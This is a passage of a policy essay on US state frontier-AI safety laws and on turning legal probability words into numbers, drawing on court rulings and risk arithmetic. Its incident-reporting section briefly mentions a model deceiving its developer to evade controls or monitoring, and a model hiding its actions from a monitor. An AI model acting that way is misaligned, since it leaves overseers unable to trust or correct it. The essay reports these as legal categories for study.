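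The bill also listed four considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how closely it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. All four concern the developer's conduct, which a court can examine more easily than the probability of an attack. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described reasonable care as the default standard in common law, which does not require developers to prevent every harm. But the ban on release did not mention care, so a developer that had done everything properly would still have had to hold back a model whose remaining risk was unreasonable.

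New York's legislators passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

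A rule about harm inflicted by other people could have greatly weakened the ban. Harm by a human attacker counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or security was a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. A developer could argue that an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is not a probable consequence. New York's attorney general could reply that some attempt at misuse is close to certain among hundreds of millions of users. Both would be right, because the developer is describing one particular attack and the attorney general is describing any attempt at misuse. The drafters did not specify which they meant.

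Neither bill required the state to approve a model before its release. In California, the developer would have had up to 30 days after first making the model available to send the attorney general a signed statement assessing the possible harms and the risk that its protocol might fail. On release day, the bans would therefore have relied on the developer's own estimate, and the prospect of a lawsuit would have been the developer's reason to make it carefully.

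### Why the bans failed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill focused on a model's size when the danger depends on its use, so it would miss small models in high-risk settings and overregulate large ones in harmless settings. His objection is about which models to cover and does not address whether "unreasonable risk" was a workable test. SB 53 became law a year later with its own compute threshold and no ban.

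The bill's supporters argued from the size of the possible harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn of dangers up to human extinction. The same committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 sets out the case against waiting for stronger evidence: if capabilities leap suddenly, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk. This argument supports acting on low or uncertain probabilities, but it doesn't establish how low a probability is enough.

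Even SB 53 was narrowed in the legislature. Amendments made to meet objections removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and took assessments of internal use out of the public reports. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to replace its whole text with California's law or veto it. Alex Bores, the bill's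 Assembly sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions.

The free-market Reason Foundation objected more pointedly, in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what an unreasonable risk was. That overstates the power in the bill, which let the attorney general bring a civil action for a court to decide. But a developer facing a possible lawsuit would have had to guess the attorney general's view with little guidance from the bill. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, made the sponsors' case by comparing AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison supports safeguards in general better than it supports a ban based on probability, because regulators can't estimate the likelihood of the AI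 harms at issue by counting past cases, as they can with car crashes.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* removes the ban by repealing the original article and replacing it with one based on California's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that finds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe must publish a summary of its assessment and can then release the model, unless its own framework commits it to withholding the model.

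The new trigger probably covers more risks than the old one, because the minimum number of casualties fell from 100 to 51 and a risk can be material even if it is reasonable to run. But the duty it imposes is much lighter, which answers part of Hochul's objection even though "material" is no more specific than "unreasonable". A developer that misjudges a vague word in a disclosure rule may publish too little, but under a ban the same mistake could have made its product illegal.

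New York's law is slightly more demanding than California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" their risks, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" them. New York's regulator must agree before a developer can report on internal use less often than every three months. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can make rules, including further reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It might use this power to make developers state the probabilities behind their summaries.

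### Reporting incidents

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or copies them out without authority, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
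- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the item on deception requires a developer to judge probability before anyone has been hurt, and the developer must judge a change in risk. If the deception moves the developer's estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk is ten times higher but has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The developer could call that increase material or immaterial, depending on whether it measures the ratio between the two estimates or the difference.

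A catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable, so after a disaster that no one could have foreseen, a developer could argue that the item on materialised risk did not apply. It would still have to report the disaster if another item did.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California requires a developer to report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose an engineer finds logs on 2 March suggesting that a model hid its actions from a monitor, and the company confirms this on 10 March. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report is due on 5 March. If "discovering" means confirming, the California report is due on 25 March. New York's rule gives the company less reason to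 delay its investigation but produces more false alarms.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an "imminent risk" of death or serious physical injury. The report then goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. "Imminent" refers to how soon the harm may come, and neither legislature specified how likely it must be.

Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, developers would have had to report many events that hurt nobody. The theft of a model's weights, for example, would have been reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the laws that passed, a theft without injury is not reportable on its own, even if the thieves could later use the model for an attack. California's legislators narrowed several categories in this way during the negotiations over SB 53. The change spares developers some difficult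 estimates but deprives the agencies of evidence about near misses.

### Protecting employees who raise the alarm

Employees may know that a published estimate is too low. California's SB 53 protects them if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. SB 53 also protects employees who report that the developer has violated the law itself. But it does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model, so a worried employee may have only the danger test to rely on.

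An employee can meet the test without being right, as long as they have good grounds. A biologist whose tests show the model correcting errors in a recipe for a pathogen can point to a specific danger, but a general fear of powerful AI would not be enough. It is unclear whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "substantial" or "material", and the employee has to judge both, usually without a lawyer. An anonymous report inside a large developer requires only a good-faith belief.

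SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an "unreasonable risk". Neither New York's amended act nor the version legislators first passed has a section on whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on other laws.

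In California, an employee who sues a developer for retaliation has to show that raising the alarm more probably than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then meet a higher standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first to require independent audits and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

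The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from a reasonable belief, with California's danger test for whistleblowers. Starting in 2028, developers must publish a framework and undergo yearly audits. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking.

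The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and does not estimate the risk. If the developer's framework describes a weak method and the staff follow it carefully, the auditor can record substantial compliance even if the resulting estimate is a hundred times too low. The auditor can question the estimate itself only because the section under audit also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's own tests pointed to a risk of 1 in 100 and its public summary described the risk as negligible, the auditor would have reason to report the discrepancy.

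### Colorado's duty, adopted and dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concerned a kind of harm that is much easier to count. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the "deployers" who use them, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The law set no minimum number of victims. A court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed certain steps, such as documenting its systems and assessing their effects, but an opponent could rebut the presumption.

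A developer also had 90 days to notify the attorney general and its customers after it discovered that its system had caused discrimination, or after a deployer credibly reported that the system had caused discrimination or was "reasonably likely" to have done so. Suppose a lender's tool approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, but its cause is uncertain because differences in income or debt might explain it. The developer can investigate the cause with data it already has or can collect.

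The duty never took effect. Legislators had moved its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026), and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI had sued in April, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive, 2026). The complaint therefore challenged the definition of the harm more than how foreseeable the harm had to be. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

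Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Critics had argued that the old duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected to the change. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care and the risk management programmes among the important safeguards that legislators removed.

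The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly replaces forecasts of harm with facts about how companies use a system. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care, which means that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. It must also offer a human review on request, as far as is commercially reasonable.

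The CV tool in the EU example would fall outside this law if it only copied details into a form, because the law excludes narrow procedural tasks that produce no prediction or inference about a person. The tool's maker would then not need to estimate how many applicants lose a fair chance.

Some less central provisions still use likelihood words. Worse prices or terms count as an adverse outcome if they are "reasonably likely" to materially limit someone's access to a service. Developers must also tell deployers about an update if they know, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the tool's results. But on the central matter of risk, developers now have to disclose only "known" risks, whereas the old law also covered foreseeable ones. Companies can easily comply with this rule, and investigators can check compliance against company files, but the rule also gives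 developers a reason not to test for bias.

### The state laws compared

In every one of these laws and bills, a company makes the first estimate.

| Law | Trigger words | Size of harm | First estimator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Developer | Ban on release |
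| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages | Large developer | Ban on deployment |
| California SB 53 (2025) | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large developer | Published framework and summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
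| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | "foreseeable and material risk" | As in SB 53 | Large developer | Published framework and summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | "foreseeable and material risk" | As in SB 53 | Large developer | As in New York, with a yearly outside audit |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024, replaced) | "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination | No minimum | Developer and deployer | Reasonable care; disclosure within 90 days |
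| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | "known" risks; tool "materially influences" a decision | No minimum | Developer and deployer | Notices, explanations and human review |

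## Turning legal words into numbers

Whoever estimates a risk has to decide what range of probabilities words such as "reasonably likely", "significant" and "material" cover. Psychologists have found that most readers take "likely" to mean a chance of roughly 60% to 80%. Judges have interpreted such words for decades in cases about child protection, murder and pollution, and several courts have ruled that a chance below half can count as "likely".

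### How readers understand the words

In 1951, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his board warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had about 65% in mind, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

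Kent and a colleague tried to solve the problem with a conversion table. They first attached odds to 11 expressions, but found that they were drawing finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" was 93%, give or take 6 points. "Probable", with "likely" as an accepted synonym, was 75%, give or take 12. The lowest band, "almost certainly not", was 7%, give or take 5.

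In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. The analysts chose a probability for each of 41 expressions, and the officials rated a shorter list. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts placing it close to 70%. "Serious possibility" did not, and neither did "could", which the developers' own thresholds under California's SB 53 depend on. The officials tended to assign the expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did, which matches Kent's experience.

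A published definition helps less than one might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, defines "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the scientists had meant, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

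One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button at any time to open the panel's conversion table. The other two groups saw numbers printed beside each word, either the panel's official range or a narrower one. The share of best estimates outside the official range was 53% without printed numbers and 41% with them. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the panel's limit of 10%.

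The conversion table alone did much less. Excluding "more likely than not", only 14% of the ranges given by people who could consult the table fell entirely within the official limits, compared with 6% for people without it. Legislators who define "likely" only once, in a definitions article, therefore risk readers not applying that definition later in the law.

The volunteers were not lawyers, and some of the sentences contained double negatives, such as a statement that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. That may partly explain the trouble with "very unlikely". But the main result held up in a much larger 2014 study by Budescu and others of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, most of them read "very likely" as about 70%. Printing the numbers beside the most extreme words doubled the share of readings that matched the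 panel's definitions.

Official bodies also disagree with one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% at NATO, while the IPCC's range extends to 100%. "Very unlikely" means below 10% for the IPCC but 5% to 20% in American intelligence reports. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 people. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research unanimously criticises using probability words without numbers.

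All these scales are too coarse for AI law at the low probabilities that matter for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A 1 in 200 chance of a mass-casualty attack would get the same label as a 1 in 200 million chance, although hardly anyone would want the law to treat them alike.

### How courts have read "likely"

*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, reports that readers usually take "likely" to mean 60% to 80%, but that context can change this significantly. Judges also adjust their reading to context, above all to what the law is meant to prevent.

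English courts can take a child into care if the child is "likely to suffer" significant harm. The House of Lords interpreted this phrase in *In re H. (Minors)* (1996), where a 15-year-old girl had accused her mother's partner of years of sexual abuse. A jury acquitted him, but the local council still sought care orders for her three younger sisters. Lord Nicholls rejected the parents' argument that "likely" meant more likely than not. He read it as a real possibility, one that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. He gave the example of a walker who asks whether rain is likely and wants to know if there is a risk worth taking seriously. He also reasoned that a child facing a 40% risk may need protection as much as one facing a 60% risk.

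The council still lost, because a majority of the judges also required it to prove the facts behind its prediction. The trial judge had thought the girl might well be telling the truth but was not persuaded that she was. In a hypothetical case, if there is a 40% chance that the abuse happened, and a 50% chance that the man would harm a younger sister if it did, the risk to the sister is at least 20%. But under the majority's rule, the allegation is unproven, so the court gives it no weight. If the chance that the abuse happened rises to 60%, the court treats the abuse as a fact and puts the risk at 50%.

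Lord Lloyd dissented. He argued that the likelihood of future harm depends on all the evidence, including evidence too weak to prove a past event, which is how a statistician would treat it. The majority worried that parents would have to disprove every credible accusation, and the UK Supreme Court later noted that the House of Lords had twice ruled out predictions based on a mere possibility of past harm. Under the majority's rule, an AI regulator would first have to prove, for example, that a model gave testers a usable recipe for a pathogen. It could then act on a fairly small chance of misuse.

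In *Boughey v. The Queen* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a doctor who had killed a woman by pressing on the arteries in her neck. Under Tasmania's criminal code, the killing could be murder if he knew, or ought to have known, that his act was "likely to cause death". His lawyers wanted "likely" to mean a more than 50% chance, but the leading judgment defined it as a "real and not remote" chance, whether above or below 50%. In *R v Hung* (2012), a Queensland court ruled that even "probable" need not mean more probable than not, only that something "could well happen".

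The judges in *Boughey* also explained why they would not give juries a percentage. A person who commits a violent act rarely calculates the odds first, so asking a jury to turn what he knew into a number would "border on the unreal". They added that citizens should be able to understand a criminal code in its ordinary words. The first reason is weak for a company that has months to test a model before release and a legal duty to assess its risks. The second is also weaker, since the people who must follow a law on frontier models are mostly engineers and compliance lawyers.

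These judgments have no authority over the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, but they show how far a court can depart from a word's everyday meaning.

| Who is reading "likely" | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kent's table | 63% to 87% |
| Analysts in Wark's survey | 60% to 80% |
| IPCC | above 66% |
| House of Lords, on children at risk | a real possibility, even if below 50% |
| High Court of Australia, on murder | a real and not remote chance, above or below 50% |

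Courts also distinguish how large a risk must be from how sure the court must be that it is that large. In the High Court of Australia's *Simpson v The Queen* (1998), the judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused ought to have known of a "real and not remote" chance of death, which is a very high standard of proof for a modest level of risk. A law on AI has to set both. Suppose a regulator can act only when a model's yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the evaluators think there is a 60% chance that it does. The regulator can act if the law requires proof on the balance of probabilities, but not if it requires clear and convincing evidence.

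### "Significant risk" and the size of the harm

American judges came closer to naming a number in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had cut the permitted level in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level was known to be safe. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down because the agency had not first found that the existing level posed a "significant risk".

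Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, gave an example at each end of the scale. If the odds were one in a billion that someone would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider it significant. He added that the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency should decide, in the first instance, where to draw the line.

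The two examples look a million times apart, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years drinks about 128,000 glasses, for a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. That is only eight times smaller than the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. If 200 million people drank that much, about 365 would die from it each year. Lawyers who quote "one in a billion" as a safe level without the words "a drink" are therefore quoting the wrong number.

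The evidence on benzene itself raised the same difficulty. An industry witness had testified that existing levels would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. That is a risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, which sounds small, but about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is close to the level Stevens called significant. OSHA had rejected this estimate as too low but declined to give a precise one of its own. Stevens required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though he did not demand an exact probability and allowed cautious assumptions where reputable scientists supported them. Four dissenting judges thought OSHA had already found enough to justify the limit, even though nobody could calculate how many lives it would save.

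Four years earlier, another court had tied the required probability to the size of the harm. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to phase down lead in petrol under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. A panel of judges rejected the rules in January 1975 (ELR, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1975), but the full court upheld them the next year (ruling available from Justia). Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency could act only if harm was "probable". The full court replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a less likely harm can endanger the public as much as a more likely one if it is more severe.

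They relied on a case about asbestos-like waste that a mining company had dumped into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the fibres caused cancer was inconclusive, but the court ordered the company to stop dumping because the possible harm was grave. It gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was uncertain, so the probability of harm affected the remedy as well as the decision to act.

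In the *Ethyl* ruling, the judges described the risk required for action as inversely proportional to the harm. Taken literally, this means that if a 1 in 10 chance is enough to act against something that would kill 10 people, then 1 in 1,000 is enough for 1,000 deaths and 1 in a million for a million. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. English judges use the same idea without the strict proportion. In *In re S-B (Children)* (2009), Lady Hale wrote that a smaller likelihood justifies immediate action when a child may be killed than when a child may miss school.

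This reading of the law suits catastrophic AI risk, but under the same strictly proportional formula, a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone on Earth would be enough to act. Nobody can tell such a probability apart from zero. The sliding scale therefore needs a floor, perhaps a requirement that evaluators can describe a credible route to the harm. Stevens's "significant risk" is one such floor, although he set it for harm to individual workers and did not say whether it should be lower for a disaster.

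### A table of probability and severity

EU officials have already put numbers on a sliding scale, for ordinary consumer products. In 2019 the European Commission issued guidelines for the EU's rapid alert system, which national authorities use to warn one another about dangerous goods. The official estimates the chance that a product will injure someone during its foreseeable lifetime, decides how bad the injury would be, and reads off a grade. Leaving out minor injuries that need only first aid, the table works like this:

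| Chance over the product's lifetime | Injury with recovery within about six months | Lasting injury, usually needing a hospital stay | Death or severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High |
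| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low |

Each step up in severity lowers the probability needed for a given grade by a factor of ten, much as the judges in *Ethyl* proposed.

The assistant that answers questions about medicines has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a serious injury in each conversation. A user who has 50 conversations a year for three years has 150 conversations, so the chance of injury over that time is about 1 in 670,000. The risk is medium if the injury is death and low if it is a lasting injury that puts someone in hospital. If the true error rate is ten times higher, both grades rise by one step, to high and medium. An estimator therefore only needs to get the order of magnitude right, which is often the best anyone can do.

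A weakness of this method is that the result depends on the lifetime the company assumes. If it assumes people use each version of the assistant for only one year, the chance of death comes out at 1 in 2 million and the risk falls to low. Software has no obvious lifetime, and a company that replaces its model every few months could always choose a short one. The table also grades the risk to an individual user, so the grade is the same for a thousand users as for a billion. At a billion users, a 1 in 2 million chance of death would mean 500 deaths. A regulator adapting the table for frontier models would have to add columns for dozens, thousands and millions of casualties, and count harm to everyone the model could affect.

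### Choosing the event and the period

The AI Act leaves open which event and period a probability should cover, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, and that choice can greatly change the probability. If a harm has probability *p* in each conversation and there are *n* independent conversations, the expected number of harms is *n* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the medicines assistant, *p* is 1 in 100 million. If the assistant grows to a billion conversations a year, the expected number of injuries that year is 10, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%.

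The near-certainty of at least one injury depends on the conversations being independent, and for software they often are not. Suppose the assistant is harmless in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a faulty update makes it repeat the same wrong dose, injuring 100 people. The average is still 10 injuries a year and 1 in 100 million per conversation, but the chance of at least one injury in a given year is only 10%. Clustered failures can therefore greatly change the chance of at least one injury without changing the expected harm. An estimator who reports only that chance should also explain how the failures are linked.

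Counting single interactions can hide harms that are small each time. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. A provider that assesses one post at a time will find almost no risk, even if the effects add up to serious harm over a year.

Providers can also exploit this choice by picking whichever interpretation of probability, severity or their combination puts a system in a lower category. Gasiola and colleagues call this a form of risk hacking. Under a law that bans any product more likely than not to injure someone in a year, the medicines assistant would fail by a wide margin. If its maker split it into 20 separately branded products with 50 million conversations each, every product would have an expected 0.5 injuries a year and a 39% chance of causing at least one. All 20 would be lawful, but together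 they would still cause an expected 10 injuries a year.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the assistant, that could mean reporting the chance per conversation, per user per year and across all users, along with the expected number of injuries. This takes little extra work, because all four can be calculated from one error rate and one usage figure. Reporting them all makes it much harder to choose a unit that makes the risk look small, although it doesn't correct a false error rate.

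### Expected harm or severity first

Once an estimator has a probability and a severity, the law still has to combine them. The simplest method is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected harm = P(harm 1) × severity of harm 1 + P(harm 2) × severity of harm 2 + …

Gasiola and colleagues accept that this is the most straightforward reading of the AI Act's definition of risk, but they object that an extremely severe harm with a very low probability can then count as minimal risk. They think the Act points instead to a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first asks whether the possible harm is grave enough and only then assesses how likely it is. A "probability-first" approach reverses the order.

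The order matters, as two imaginary systems show. System A has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. System B has a 1 in 2 chance each year of killing one person, so its expected harm is 0.5 deaths a year.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate if expected deaths exceed 0.2 a year | Not regulated | Regulated |
| Severity first: consider only events that would kill more than 50 | Goes on to a probability test | Not considered |
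| Probability first: consider only events with a yearly chance above 1 in 100 | Not considered | Goes on to a severity test |

SB 53 works much like the severity-first row. Its 50-casualty threshold excludes System B from the definition of catastrophic risk, however likely its harm is. That is defensible for a law aimed at catastrophes, as long as another law covers System B, which on average kills five times as many people.

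The evidence is mixed on how the AI Act weighs probability and severity. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act restricts some practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, without asking how likely they are to cause harm. They also see the list of high-risk uses as a judgement about severity, with probability considered only when a provider claims an exemption. This reading fits the Act's structure well, but the Act's definition of risk gives probability and severity equal standing, and an EU court could decide that a provider who multiplied the two had read the definition correctly.

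Their own proposal combines severity with a wider comparison of costs and benefits. The regulator would weigh the system's expected risk without regulation, the benefits of its purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what the regulation would cost everyone involved. This comparison explains why the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons but otherwise bans it. It also gives a provider more quantities to dispute, including benefits, which are at least as easy to exaggerate as risks are to play down.

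### From a word to a range

The shopping assistant that hurries people into loans, leaving about 1 in 1,000 users in serious debt, shows how a lawyer might put these pieces together. To decide whether it is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and so banned in the EU, the lawyer could work through these steps:

1. State the event, the people and the period. The harm might be serious debt for a given user within a year, or for a group of users among the million who have the assistant.
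2. Find the outer limits of the word. Everyday usage suggests at least 60%, while the English and Australian cases suggest that any real possibility could count.
3. Adjust for severity. Serious debt is worse than an unwanted purchase and less grave than death, so the threshold should fall between the two.
4. Decide how sure to be. If the data are consistent with anything from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, a cautious company would use 1 in 500.
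5. Write down the result in words and numbers, with reasons.

For a given user, even 1 in 500 is far below the everyday meaning of "likely". Across a million users, the central estimate is a thousand people in serious debt, so harm to some of them is almost certain. The company's position therefore depends almost entirely on the first step, and hardly at all on the percentage attached to "reasonably likely". If the regulator may count harm to a group, as the article's wording suggests, the company would struggle to defend the assistant under any reading of "likely".

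### Should the statute contain a number?

The best reason to write a number into the law is that it reveals disagreement early. Kent's colleagues approved the same phrase with odds from 20% to 80% in mind, and legislators who vote for "material risk" may be just as divided without knowing it. With a number, a developer can also know what limit applies before it spends money on a model, and an auditor can check whether the developer compared its estimate with the right limit.

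Another argument is democratic. In a separate opinion in the benzene case, Justice Rehnquist argued that elected representatives should make the hard choice between workers' lives and industry's costs themselves, and complained that Congress had avoided it by telling the agency to protect workers "to the extent feasible". How much catastrophic risk to accept in return for better AI is the same kind of choice, and each developer now largely makes it alone.

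Opponents reply that a number would suggest precision that nobody has. Kent called his critics "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". The critics have a stronger case in AI than they had against Kent. If the legal limit for a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year and credible estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the limit doesn't settle whether the developer may release the model. Even in scientific reports, two identical percentages can rest on different ideas of what a probability is. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, found that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian methods.

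A fixed number also encourages gaming. A developer with that range of estimates has a strong incentive to report 1 in 12,000, and an auditor would struggle to prove that figure wrong. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, the limit should also depend on the severity of the harm, because a likelihood that is sensible for 50 deaths is far too lenient for 50 million.

However, vague words are easier to game than numbers. A company can manipulate its estimate in either case, but a vague word also lets it choose what the word means, and it can leave either choice unstated. False precision is a problem mainly when the law uses a single figure. Wark argued that definitions in ranges need not be artificially precise, and that people can revise them as usage changes. The EU's product-safety table supports him, since each of its bands spans a factor of ten and its probability threshold falls as the injury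 gets worse.

The case for a numerical threshold is therefore strongest for harms that companies can count, such as wrong doses, faulty CV forms or banned images. For catastrophes, a legislature would do better to define the event, the population and the period in the statute, which requires no data, and to have a regulator publish probability bands for each level of severity. The regulator could revise the bands as evidence improves. Budescu and colleagues similarly recommend that scientific reports define events precisely, print a numerical range beside each probability word, and make the range as wide as the evidence requires.

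## Building the estimate

Estimating a catastrophic risk means working out the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage a success would do. The estimator needs each figure with and without the AI model, because laws such as SB 53 cover only harm to which a model materially contributes. The arithmetic is simple, but for the worst harms most of the inputs are judgements, so reasonable people can reach totals that differ by a factor of ten.

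### The basic calculation

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success per attempt × harm per success

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, and the expected number of deaths is 10. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the yearly chance becomes 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%, and expected deaths rise to 50, of which the model accounts for 40.

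The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the others at 10 attempts, a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 deaths.

| Input varied | Range | Yearly chance of at least one success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
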